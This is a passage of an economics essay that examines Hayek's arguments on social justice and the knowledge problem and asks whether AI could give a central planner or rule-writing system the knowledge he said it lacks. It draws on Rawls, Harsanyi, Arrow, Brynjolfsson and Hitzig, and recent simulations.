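Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, makes two objections that seem right. The first is that Hayek's opening step narrows the idea of responsibility. Hayek began by allowing that a state of affairs can be unjust if someone is responsible for "allowing it to come about", but then counted only results that somebody intended or foresaw. A parliament that could change tenancy law, and knows roughly how that law affects poor tenants, is responsible in the broader sense. The second objection is that Hayek's case works only against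 distribution according to individual merit. Someone who wants the lowest incomes to be as high as possible need not judge what each person deserves, and can use taxes and schools while leaving wages to the market.

Hayek nearly conceded the point in his remarks on the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He applied these principles to basic institutions, such as the constitution and the system of property, and held that whatever distribution results from just institutions is itself just. Hayek agreed, and wrote that the differences between them were "more verbal than substantial". Levy complains in *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders* that Hayek never seriously engaged with Rawls's book.

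Hayek and Rawls agree only in part. In an endnote, Hayek quotes an earlier passage where Rawls lists what must be in place for market results to count as just, including equality of opportunity, a social minimum and government action to keep property and wealth widely spread over time. In his book, Rawls added that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He therefore judged rules partly by the incomes they tend to produce in each social position, which goes well beyond anything Hayek accepted.

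*The Mirage of Social Justice*, a review in Reason, pointed out that Hayek's formal tests would allow a rule that nobody may earn more than twice as much as anyone else, because the rule, like compulsory worship, is general in form. Hayek's best answer is that the rule would wreck the signals that guide people's work, since a surgeon could not take another patient without checking the lowest income in the country. But that answer relies on the rule's effects, so he cannot object to judging rules by their foreseeable results.

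Hayek also supported an assured minimum income for everyone who cannot earn enough in the market. He thought people might regard it either as insurance that benefits everyone or as a moral duty to those who cannot help themselves. This is consistent with his other views because the state pays the income outside the market and leaves wages alone. Still, a parliament that chooses between 500 and 800 a month has to weigh the needs of recipients against those of taxpayers, which Hayek evidently thought it could do.

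### A person picked at random

Hayek did offer a standard for judging societies. He thought the best society is the one we would choose for our children if we knew that chance would decide their position in it. He concluded that the law should make the chances of a person picked at random as good as possible.

Hayek traced the idea to the summer of 1940, when he was living in London and people in neutral countries offered to take in his children. He had to compare the United States, Argentina and Sweden without knowing what sort of family the children would join, and preferred America because its class distinctions were less sharp. He added that he had tacitly assumed the family would be white, which left out race, one of the chances that matter most to a person picked at random in America.

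The standard sounds like something to maximise, but it is not yet precise enough. Suppose two sets of rules would lead to these yearly incomes, in thousands:

| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 10 | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| Society B | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

Someone who cares only about average income chooses A. Someone who values every doubling of income equally chooses B, because she considers the gamble in A only as good as a guaranteed income of about 26, and the gamble in B as good as one of nearly 30. Rawls's principle also favours B. Hayek gave no way of choosing between these attitudes to risk. He avoided the word "probabilities" because nobody knows the numbers, but anyone who applies the standard to a proposed law needs at least a rough idea of them.

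Hayek also wrote that the law should improve everyone's chances equally, which can conflict with improving a random person's chances as much as possible. A law that adds 30 to one third of incomes and nothing to the rest raises the average by 10, while one that adds 6 to every income raises it by only 6. He expected economic growth to reconcile the two aims over time. By his reading of American figures, someone slightly above the middle of the income scale in 1940 who had slipped two tenths down the scale by 1960 would still have had a higher income than in 1940.

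*Hayekian Social Justice* makes the standard more definite. It calls for the general rules that we can predict will give the highest average utility, or well-being, above a guaranteed floor, and it keeps Hayek's restriction to criticising one rule at a time. In this form, the standard is a recognisably utilitarian objective that someone could try to maximise.

### Can anyone weigh other people's ends?

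The economist John Harsanyi had reached a similar standard in 1953. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody in a society would choose the society with the highest average utility. In 1955 he proved a theorem that does not need this thought experiment, and it is probably the strongest reply to the claim that a society cannot have a ranking of ends.

The theorem assumes that each person, and also the planner, chooses consistently among risky prospects. Economists can then give each of them a numerical score for every outcome, such that a coin toss between two outcomes scores halfway between them. Harsanyi added one condition: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. The planner's score can then depend only on the people's scores, and it must preserve halfway points. Only a weighted sum does this:

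*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Here *W* is the planner's score, each *u* is one person's score, each *a* is that person's weight, and *b* is a constant. A planner who meets these conditions has the kind of complete ranking that Hayek said was missing.

But the theorem does not determine the weights. A person's choices among gambles show how much she prefers a house to a car compared with a car to a bicycle, but not whether she wants the house more than her neighbour does. Somebody has to make that comparison to set the weights, and people disagree about it. The French economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the result also generally breaks down when people disagree about how likely the outcomes are, as they usually do in a market like Hayek's, where traders act on different expectations.

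Governments make such comparisons anyway. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. A treatment that costs £12,000 and adds the equivalent of half a year in full health comes to £24,000 per year gained, which is within the range. People dispute such figures, but the service still allocates its budget, which refutes the claim that public bodies cannot act without a complete ethical code. Hayek could answer that the institute ranks the uses of one budget, whose size parliament has set, and that patients may still spend their own money on treatments it rejects, which they could not do under a single plan for all resources.

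The standard difficulty with building a ranking from votes is a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three projects:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinics | Houses | Railways |
| Centre | Houses | Railways | Clinics |
| South | Railways | Clinics | Houses |

Two of three groups prefer clinics to houses, two prefer houses to railways, and two prefer railways to clinics. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

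Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting three conditions: it must rank one option above another if everyone does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

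Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids this result because it counts how strongly people want things, whereas Arrow's methods use only the order of their preferences. If the North wants clinics very strongly and the other two groups care only mildly, a weighted sum puts clinics first. But someone must decide how to compare the North's wants with the South's, and a planner who does so imposes a judgement that many people may reject.

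Arrow's theorem applies equally to votes on general rules, including votes in Hayek's Legislative Assembly. Hayek's best defence is that cycles like this one need sharp disagreement, which is less common when nobody can tell whom a rule will favour. That is plausible for contract law but much less so for inheritance tax, where most voters have a fair idea whether a rule will favour them.

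## Whether AI gives a planner the missing knowledge

Even if a country agreed on one ranking of ends, its planner would still need to know about tin mines, ovens and railways. Since the 1960s, defenders of planning have hoped that computers would supply this knowledge or reduce the need for it. But by 1945 Hayek had stopped basing his argument on the difficulty of the calculations. AI therefore matters to his argument mainly if it can learn what people know but cannot write down, or find out what people now discover by competing.

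### Planning by computer before AI

At the end of his life, Lange returned to his dispute with Hayek in "The Computer and the Market". He wrote that he could now answer Hayek simply by putting the equations on an electronic computer and getting the solution within a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* dates the essay to 1969, but it appeared in 1967, two years after Lange's death. Lange still saw a use for markets where a problem was too large for any machine, and he expected computers to help most with long-term investment, for which current prices are a poor guide. He did not answer Hayek's question of where the figures in the equations would come from.

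In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning, and the CIA set up a task force to study the threat. According to Cosmos Institute, the network would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused to pay for it. The case therefore doesn't show whether the network would have worked.

Chile got further with Cybersyn, a system that the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed from 1971 for Salvador Allende's socialist government. State factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer program looked for unusual changes. Officials were meant to step in only when a factory failed to deal with a problem itself. The coup of 1973 ended the project before it was complete. Fernández Salguero (2026) points out in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that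 Cybersyn was a feedback system in which people made the decisions, and that it never showed that anyone could optimise a national economy. Cybersyn also left most local facts with the people in the factories, as Hayek would have advised.

In the 1990s Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, proposed something closer to a full plan. Planners would start with the final goods that people want and look up how much of inputs such as steel and power each one needs. They would then work out what it takes to make those inputs, and repeat this until the totals stopped changing. The calculation is quick because most products use only a few others directly. Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds of such a calculation for 2,600 made-up industries in less than a hundredth of a second.

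Finding the best plan is much harder than finding one that is merely consistent. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) imagines a problem with ten billion variables and a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second. Older methods are guaranteed to finish within about three billion years, and the best method now known in theory within about six days. The problem is harder still if it includes factories that cannot be built in fractions, because no known method can solve every large problem of that type in a reasonable time. But as Ova notes, markets do not find the best plan either, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer them.

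### Who should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) makes the most detailed case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. It models a firm rather than a country. A chain with a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager, illustrates the model. All three can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. Each gets the average of what they would add to the business by joining it, taken over every order in which the three could join. The managers can do business with each other only through headquarters.

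Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do without the others. A manager who owns her café can go on running it if the bargaining fails, so she keeps more of what her effort earns and has more reason to work hard. Since part of the gain always goes to somebody else, all three try less hard than would be best for the chain, and giving each of them a stronger reason to try makes the chain more productive.

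The result depends on two numbers:

- The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more an extra bit of effort is worth when headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of one. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of her effort's value that a manager could get by running her café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a week spent learning local tastes adds 12 to what a manager and headquarters can earn together from her café. If α is 0.5, it adds 6 to what she can earn alone. Under the bargaining rule, she gets half of what the week adds to her earnings alone, a sixth of what it adds to her joint earnings with headquarters, and a third of what it adds to the joint earnings of all three. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

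If she owns her café, the other two parts give her 3 + 2 = 5. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to run alone, but her week is now worth 12λ to the pair, because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Her part of that is 2λ. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if λ is more than 2.5. For any level of autonomy, the condition is

λ > 1 + 3α

This condition is enough for central ownership to be better, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if what headquarters does matters much more than what the managers do.

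This assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's case by treating that knowledge as an asset that the manager cannot hand over and without which her ovens are useless. Owning the second café then gives headquarters no advantage when it bargains with the first manager, because it cannot run the second café without that café's manager. The 2λ in the example shrinks to 2, compared with 5 if the first manager owns her own café. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so the managers should own the cafés.

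Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's view that the person on the spot should decide, but their argument is rather different. Hayek thought that person would decide better because of what she already knows, and he granted that socialist managers might be as eager as private ones. In the model, ownership matters because it makes the manager more eager to learn.

AI matters here when it makes the manager's knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. AI turns paper archives and records into data that anyone in the firm can search, it learns skills from recordings of experts at work, and it finds patterns that no person could. A shopkeeper might once have been the only one who knew that a customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see this in the till data. If headquarters can own the knowledge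 along with the ovens, the first comparison applies again, and central ownership is better whenever λ is more than 1 + 3α.

### How much headquarters can process

Even with all the knowledge in hand, headquarters may not be able to think about every café at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of the cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

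λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For ten cafés with α at 0.5, the second bracket is about 1.61, and the threshold falls quickly as headquarters can handle more:

| Cafés headquarters can process | λ must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

If headquarters can process information from only two cafés, coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than eight times as valuable, which seems implausible for cafés. If it can process information from all ten, coordination need only make that effort 61 per cent more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move firms down this table, because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest, whereas one estimate puts conscious human thought at 60 bits a second.

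The table probably exaggerates the change. In the model, a headquarters that owns ten cafés and can process two gets nothing from working with the managers of the other eight. A real chain would let those managers run their cafés themselves, or sell the cafés to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give no estimates of λ or α for any real firm, so their model shows what to measure but doesn't settle the question.

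### Cookies and supermarkets

Their evidence begins with Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s. A computer system at headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers, not the store managers, decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017, while the four largest retailers' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Other studies find that firms which spend heavily on information technology grow larger.

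Almost all of this happened before modern AI, through satellites, databases and till systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this when they say that past trends need not continue. Their one example of a language model running a shop is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which the shop lost money and the model made some absurd choices. Small retailers may also have lost ground for other reasons, such as the discounts suppliers give large buyers.

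Chain stores are also limited evidence about planning a whole economy, because a chain can rely on the market around it. Ova observes that Walmart plans what happens inside the company, but prices outside it discipline it. Its buyers know what flour costs because millers also sell to others, and customers who dislike the selection can go elsewhere. A national planner would have neither advantage. Avi Goldfarb, an economist who discussed the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig paper at the request of its publishers, wrote in a footnote to *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that he had "quibbles with the leap" from a model of the firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

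### What AI was bad at in 2025

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig considered the objection that people would remain better than AI at some kinds of decisions. They mentioned physical skills such as folding laundry, reading facial expressions, learning from a few examples and, above all, handling rare situations with little data. They expected this advantage to shrink as AI systems gathered data on rarer cases and learned from fewer examples.

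An AI planner that is much better than people on average could still make mistakes in rare situations, and its mistakes would matter more because one system would make the same ones everywhere. By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in December 2025 it recalled their software because some of them had driven past stopped school buses.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also asked whether AI systems themselves might work better as many independent decision-makers than as one. They cited studies in which a single strong AI agent beat a team. *MarketBench* (2026) tested a market in which AI models bid for tasks as contractors bid for jobs. In two runs of the same set-up, the bidders completed 29 and 23 of 50 tasks. Part of the trouble was that the models overrated their chances of success and so won work they could not do. After each model received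 a summary of its own past results, the market completed 28 tasks, compared with 27 for a central program that handed out the work. That one-task difference is much smaller than the six-task gap between the two identical runs. The market also improved only after somebody had kept a record of every bidder's performance, while Hayek's market relies on bidders who know their own business.

### When the managers have AI too

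Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. People at headquarters who understand marketing and supply chains have much tacit knowledge, whereas a franchise manual already spells out much of what a local manager does. AI that makes knowledge transferable might therefore let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

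In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, Goldfarb is saying that AI raises α as well as *K*. If a manager with a good AI system could earn 90 per cent of her effort's value alone instead of 50 per cent, the threshold for a headquarters that can process all ten cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.1. Whether central ownership is better then depends on the size of the coordination gain, which AI may also change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they think the gains from coordination will usually be larger. Neither side has the measurements to settle the question.

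Goldfarb's argument depends on AI being widely available. He pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users, which supports him. But people who all use the same few systems are not independent in every respect. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. He thought this a deeper challenge to Hayek than the idea of an AI planner, because markets themselves might not keep information decentralised. He concluded that decentralisation might now need the support of regulation, which is contrary to Hayek's usual politics.

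Acemoglu also objected to AI planning for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In his account, Stalin knew enough to prevent the famine of the early 1930s, which killed some five million Ukrainians, but used that knowledge to take more grain. Whether better information helps people depends on the planner's aims, and anyone who controls a system that allocates everything has great power over the people who depend on it.

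### Describing what one wants

According to the theorems on communication, a bidder may have to convey a billion values before anyone can be sure of the best allocation. An AI system might avoid this by asking a person a few questions in ordinary language and guessing the other values.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this in small auctions of six items, such as tablets and headphones, some of which are worth more together. Each bidder had an AI proxy that questioned the bidder and then bid for them. The standard method, which asks only about prices and particular bundles, took about ten exchanges between bidder and proxy to reach 75 per cent of the greatest possible total value. A proxy that also guessed the values of bundles nobody had mentioned took four, and one that began with an open question took two.

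The advantage did not last. A method that started with the AI's guesses and then switched to the standard questions needed about ten more exchanges than the standard method to learn a bidder's values exactly. This fits the theorems, which set the amount of communication needed for a guarantee but allow good guesses with much less.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for assigning places on university courses. Some business schools assign places by having students score courses and pairs of courses, and students often make mistakes in their scores. In the new method, a student also writes one paragraph about what she wants, and an AI model uses it to answer many questions about which of two timetables she would prefer. Students received timetables worth 19.3 per cent more to them than those based on their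 scores alone. An earlier method that asked the students themselves twenty such questions gained 14.2 per cent.

Neither experiment had human participants. In the course study, the students were computer models whose preferences existed as numbers before another program turned them into a paragraph. The researchers also gave every course unlimited places, so they tested how well the system learned preferences but not how it handled scarcity. In the auctions, the same language model played both the bidders and their proxies. A proxy could presumably predict the preferences of a copy of itself more easily than those of a stranger, although Huang and colleagues found that a different model valued the bundles similarly. They also assumed that bidders tell their proxies the truth.

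The experiments therefore leave out what Hayek thought was hard, since all the simulated people knew what they wanted and could write it down. They do suggest that people can tell a machine much of what they ordinarily want in a few sentences. Both planners and markets could use that information. In the auctions the proxies responded to prices, and easier bidding would let markets handle goods that are now too complicated for them.

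### What a planning model would learn from

Much of what an AI system could know about people's wants comes from what they have bought. Purchases are informative because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Ova argues that a planner who used such a system to replace prices and hand out goods would end these choices, and so lose the data that made the system useful.

Suppose a model has learned from past sales that the can maker stops buying tin when the price rises above 4. After the planner abolishes prices, the can maker's substitute becomes harder to make, and tin becomes worth 8 to him. In a market he would keep buying at 5, and everyone would see that he did. The planner has only the old figure and the word of the can maker, who has every reason to exaggerate.

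Ova calls this an argument and not a theorem, and says it would be defeated by a working method of finding out people's preferences without making them choose within a budget. Some methods go part of the way. A planner can measure stocks and waiting lists, and an AI system that understands metallurgy might work out that the substitute has become more costly. The planner could also give a sample of people vouchers and watch how they spend them, but a voucher is a budget, so this brings prices back on a small scale.

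Ova also relies on a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only their own valuation of an object, and either might value it more. No procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more if both are free to walk away, nobody adds money from outside, and each does best by being honest about their valuation. The theorem is less useful against planners than it seems, because it also applies to markets, and a state that can compel people to take part or subsidise the exchange is not bound by the same conditions as a private trader.

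The point about data is stronger, but it only rules out planners who abolish prices. Ova expressly leaves out schemes like Lange's, in which people still choose within budgets and their choices are still recorded. AI would also help Lange's board address several of Hayek's complaints. It could revise prices every minute, set different prices in each town, and perhaps assess every tender for a ship or a turbine. Hayek's arguments are therefore weaker against an AI version of Lange's scheme than against an AI that issues orders.

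### A planner that beat a market

Fernández Salguero's June 2026 simulation compared a planner with a market. It generates artificial economies with 150 industries, 140 firms and a table of what each industry needs from the others. The planner sees demand with an error of about 3 per cent, works out the required output of every industry and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to expected profit and prices rise or fall with shortages over ten rounds. The simulation then scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption and violations of rights.

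| | Planner | Market | Market with more arbitrage and hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss in five further economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |

The planner won in every economy and under every weighting of the losses that the program tested. A search for conditions under which it would lose found none. When fuel ran short, about 8 per cent of demand for essential goods went unmet under the planner, compared with 78 per cent under the market.

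Fernández Salguero gives several reasons to doubt that this result reveals much about real economies. The program assigns firms to industries at random, and in a typical run 61 of the 150 industries, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm at all. No firm can enter an empty industry, however high the price. In a real market, a shortage with no sellers attracts new firms, so the simulation lacks the main way markets correct themselves. A further test with a hundred more economies gave the same winner, but every one of them had the same flaw.

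The other reasons concern what the program gives the planner. Only the planner uses the table of what each industry needs, and the firms never buy inputs from one another. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero. The planner aims to meet at least 94 per cent of demand for essential goods where capacity allows, and the scoring gives extra weight to meeting that demand, while the market has no reserves or emergency purchases. Most important for Hayek's argument, the planner starts with knowledge that Hayek said it could not have, because it receives a summary, with some error added, of the local information that the program hides from everybody else.

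Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test, in which firms and the planner face the same technology, firms can enter industries at a cost, and each household and firm starts with only its own observations. That test would be worth running, especially with planners that use AI to ask questions. But unless the simulated firms could also invent things, it would only test the allocation of known goods by known methods. In the present version, innovation appears only as a penalty that grows when conditions are unstable.

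### Finding out by trying

Hayek's remaining premise was that some knowledge comes to exist only through competition. Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists interested in philosophy, bases its case against AI planning on this premise and on tacit knowledge.

Cosmos Institute's example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager who senses in a meeting that a borrower is in trouble but could not list the cues. The institute admits that a model might learn to detect the same cues from video, much as software learned to drive cars despite Polanyi's view that driving was tacit. It replies that driving is a matter of seeing and steering, while the bank manager interprets a person, has her own reputation at stake and shapes the conversation with her questions. This reply is less convincing than it sounds, because a bank cares whether the loan gets repaid. If a model predicts repayment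 better than the manager, it does not need to sense trouble the way she does. Her stake in the result gives her a reason to be careful, but it is not knowledge that a machine would lack.

The argument from discovery is better. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 against the advice of his company, whose surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. More data about what people said they wanted would not have helped, because people came to want the Walkman only once it existed. Cosmos Institute adds the economist Israel Kirzner's distinction between having the facts and noticing the opportunity they present. In Kirzner's story, a mother pays five dollars for a toy that turns out to be marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar.

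*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, makes a different distinction. It accepts that AI can advance rapidly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no one holds hidden knowledge, since the whole board is in view. A shop or a kitchen is different because its aims keep changing and its know-how is in people's heads. The company concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as the knowledge it uses. Thinking Machines sells models that customers can adapt, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the two conditions are a useful test, and an economy meets neither.

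None of this proves that only people can discover things. An AI planner could also think of a tape player that does not record, make ten thousand and see who buys them. The Walkman shows that someone had to put the product on sale before anyone could know whether people would buy it, and a machine can do that as well as a person. The Knowledge Problem blog post *AI and Economic Calculation* makes a narrower claim that holds up better. It argues that a machine has no preference of its own among uses of resources, so it has to learn from people what each use is worth to them.

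Hayek's concern about newcomers under Lange's board also applies to a single planner, who would decide which ideas get a trial. Morita could overrule his staff because he ran the company, and if he had given in, another firm could have tried the same thing. Under a single planner, an outsider has nowhere else to go if the planner's model rates their idea as hopeless, however clever the model is. The planner could set aside some capital for anyone who wants to prove it wrong and let them keep part of what they earn, but as it set aside more capital on those terms, its economy would become more like a market with one very large investor.

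## Whether one system could write the rules

A system with a smaller role than a planner's would write only the general rules that all owners follow and leave factories, shops and investments to them. Hayek could not have objected merely because the rules were designed, since he conceded that a spontaneous order can rest entirely on deliberately made rules. The three tin firms would go on using what they know, and the system would not need information about what tin is worth to any of them.

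The system would still have to forecast what sort of order each possible rule would lead to. It would need an objective for choosing among those orders, so somebody would have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, though on far fewer questions than a full plan raises. People would also have to obey the rules it wrote.

### What a rule-writer would have to predict

In *Cosmos and Taxis*, the chapter of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* on grown and made orders, Hayek treated the question of which rules produce an order, and what kind of order each produces, as a central problem of social theory. He thought the answer could only be a general forecast, which he called a pattern prediction. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) he took the theory of evolution as his model. Biologists cannot use it to predict which species will exist in a million years, but it rules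 out a great deal, and Hayek said they would have to give it up if horses began to bear foals with wings. In his Nobel lecture ten years later he compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game who knows the rules but not how fit and alert each player is at every moment, and so can say what kinds of moves to expect but not who will win.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two reasons for this limit. Nobody can collect all the data that a model of a society would need, and the model may leave something out, so that even complete data would not give a precise forecast. More sensors and faster computers help with missing data, but an incomplete model needs a better theory.

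Pattern prediction is enough for writing many rules but not for finding the best one. Someone who requires builders to leave light for their neighbours needs to know only that gaps between houses will widen and that the city will have somewhat fewer flats. But suppose a system forecasts that one version of a property law will raise average income by 1.2 per cent and another by 1.0 per cent, and either forecast could be off by a percentage point. The system cannot rank the two, though it can safely reject a third version forecast to halve incomes. A rule-writer with imprecise forecasts is much better at excluding bad rules than at choosing among decent ones.

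People also behave differently once a rule changes, so a model that has learned from their past behaviour may fail to predict the effects of a new rule. The American economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976. A partial remedy is to model individual people. In "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. That is impressive, but survey answers are much easier to predict than the ways people will find round a new law.

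Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to laws about AI itself. Regulators have to guess how fast and in which direction a technology will develop, and he thinks they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". He prefers general law on fraud, contract and harm, which judges extend case by case. He also complains that agencies' cumbersome procedures leave outdated rules in place. A machine could revise a rule overnight, but rules could then change too often. A baker who borrows for twenty years to build an oven needs the rules to last, and Hayek valued law mainly because it lets people know what to expect.

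The number of possible rules is another obstacle. A code with fifty optional clauses has more than 10^15 versions, and simulating them all at one second each would take about 36 million years. Hamilton and colleagues argue that if finding a socially optimal outcome takes exponential time, its theoretical merits hardly matter in practice. But instead of testing every version, a system could start from the existing code and change a clause or two at a time, as Hayek advised people to do.

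### Whether a mind can explain its equals

Hayek's book on psychology, *The Sensory Order* (1952), gave a deeper reason for expecting only patterns. It treated the mind as an apparatus that classifies. On this account, explaining something means building a model of it by sorting its parts into classes.

Hayek illustrated the argument with a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must react differently to many lengths. If each object can have or lack ten properties, a machine that tells them all apart needs a separate response for each of the 1,024 combinations. Hayek concluded that a classifier must be more complex than whatever it classifies, so no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself. He compared this to a calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999. The machine can add about 2.5 × 10^17 pairs of numbers, a total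 too large for it to display.

Hayek's argument proves less than he wanted. The sorting machine must handle every object it might meet, but explaining one brain requires a model of only that brain. A program can also contain a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own text, and the American mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always use its own full description. But a program cannot predict its own behaviour in every case. For example, a program can be written to predict its own answer to a yes-or-no question and then give the opposite answer, so its prediction is always wrong.

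This resembles Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and Hayek sometimes invoked Gödel. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, finds that the connection is an analogy or a metaphor. *Granice wyjaśnienia* (2013), a Polish paper on the limits of explanation, generally approves of Hayek's reasoning but notes that it rests on very strong assumptions.

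Hayek did not extend the limit to machines. He wrote that a brain of a higher order of complexity might explain ours, and that knowing the principle on which the brain works might even let us build a machine that reproduces the brain and predicts what it will do. He saw no contradiction in this, because people already build calculators whose results they cannot foresee. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine that predicts each of us better than we predict ourselves.

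### A machine inside the society it models

A system that writes a society's rules is also part of that society, and people react to what it publishes. Suppose two roads lead into a town and the system forecasts what share of drivers will take the north one. The higher the forecast, the more drivers avoid that road, so a forecast of *f* per cent leads 90 − 0.8*f* per cent to use it. If the system announces 20 per cent, 74 per cent take the road, and if it announces 70 per cent, only 34 per cent do. But if it announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent do. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If their reactions change abruptly, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if everybody takes the north road when the forecast is below 50 per cent and nobody does otherwise, every possible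 forecast is wrong.

Reactions therefore make forecasting harder but do not generally prevent it. The system's own behaviour does not prevent it either, because the system can choose a rule and then work out how others will respond, without having to predict its own choice.

Other AI systems are a more serious difficulty. If landlords, banks and taxpayers use systems about as capable as the rule-writer, it has to predict things as complex as itself, and each of them may be trying to predict it too. Hayek's limit then applies in roughly the form he gave it. One system far ahead of all the others might forecast a society in some detail, but if many systems had similar ability, each could probably predict only patterns. A writer of general rules can manage with patterns much better than a planner can.

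Hayek thought that a society arranged by one mind would be primitive, and in *Cosmos and Taxis* he added that the organiser's own mind would soon be primitive too. He thought that minds grow through contact with one another, but in such a society only the organiser could make decisions, so only the organiser would gain experience.

Some machines have improved without such contact. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed the strongest chess programs in 2017. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whatever the player thinks, and a society has no equivalent test. Evidence from language models is closer to Hayek's case. In "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval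 church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the decline stops if each new model is also trained on the original human text.

Both results fit Hayek's idea that a mind cut off from others deteriorates, though the deterioration turned out to be fairly easy to remedy. They are evidence against having one system make every decision, since it would eventually have only its own decisions to learn from. A system that wrote only general rules would keep receiving new evidence, because millions of people would still be deciding what to do under them.

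### A theorem about reachable goals

In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (June 2026), the mathematicians and economists Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues restated the basis of Mises's theory as axioms about people who act, the ends they pursue and the things they use. From these they proved, for example, that every choice has an opportunity cost. With some extra, explicitly stated assumptions, they also proved that each further unit of a good goes to a less urgent use. They then constructed a world in which Robinson Crusoe fishes and builds a boat, and used the proof checker Lean to confirm that it satisfies all the basic axioms, which shows that those axioms do not contradict one another.

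None of these theorems concerns planners. The paper does state two results about a policy-maker, but leaves their proofs to future work:

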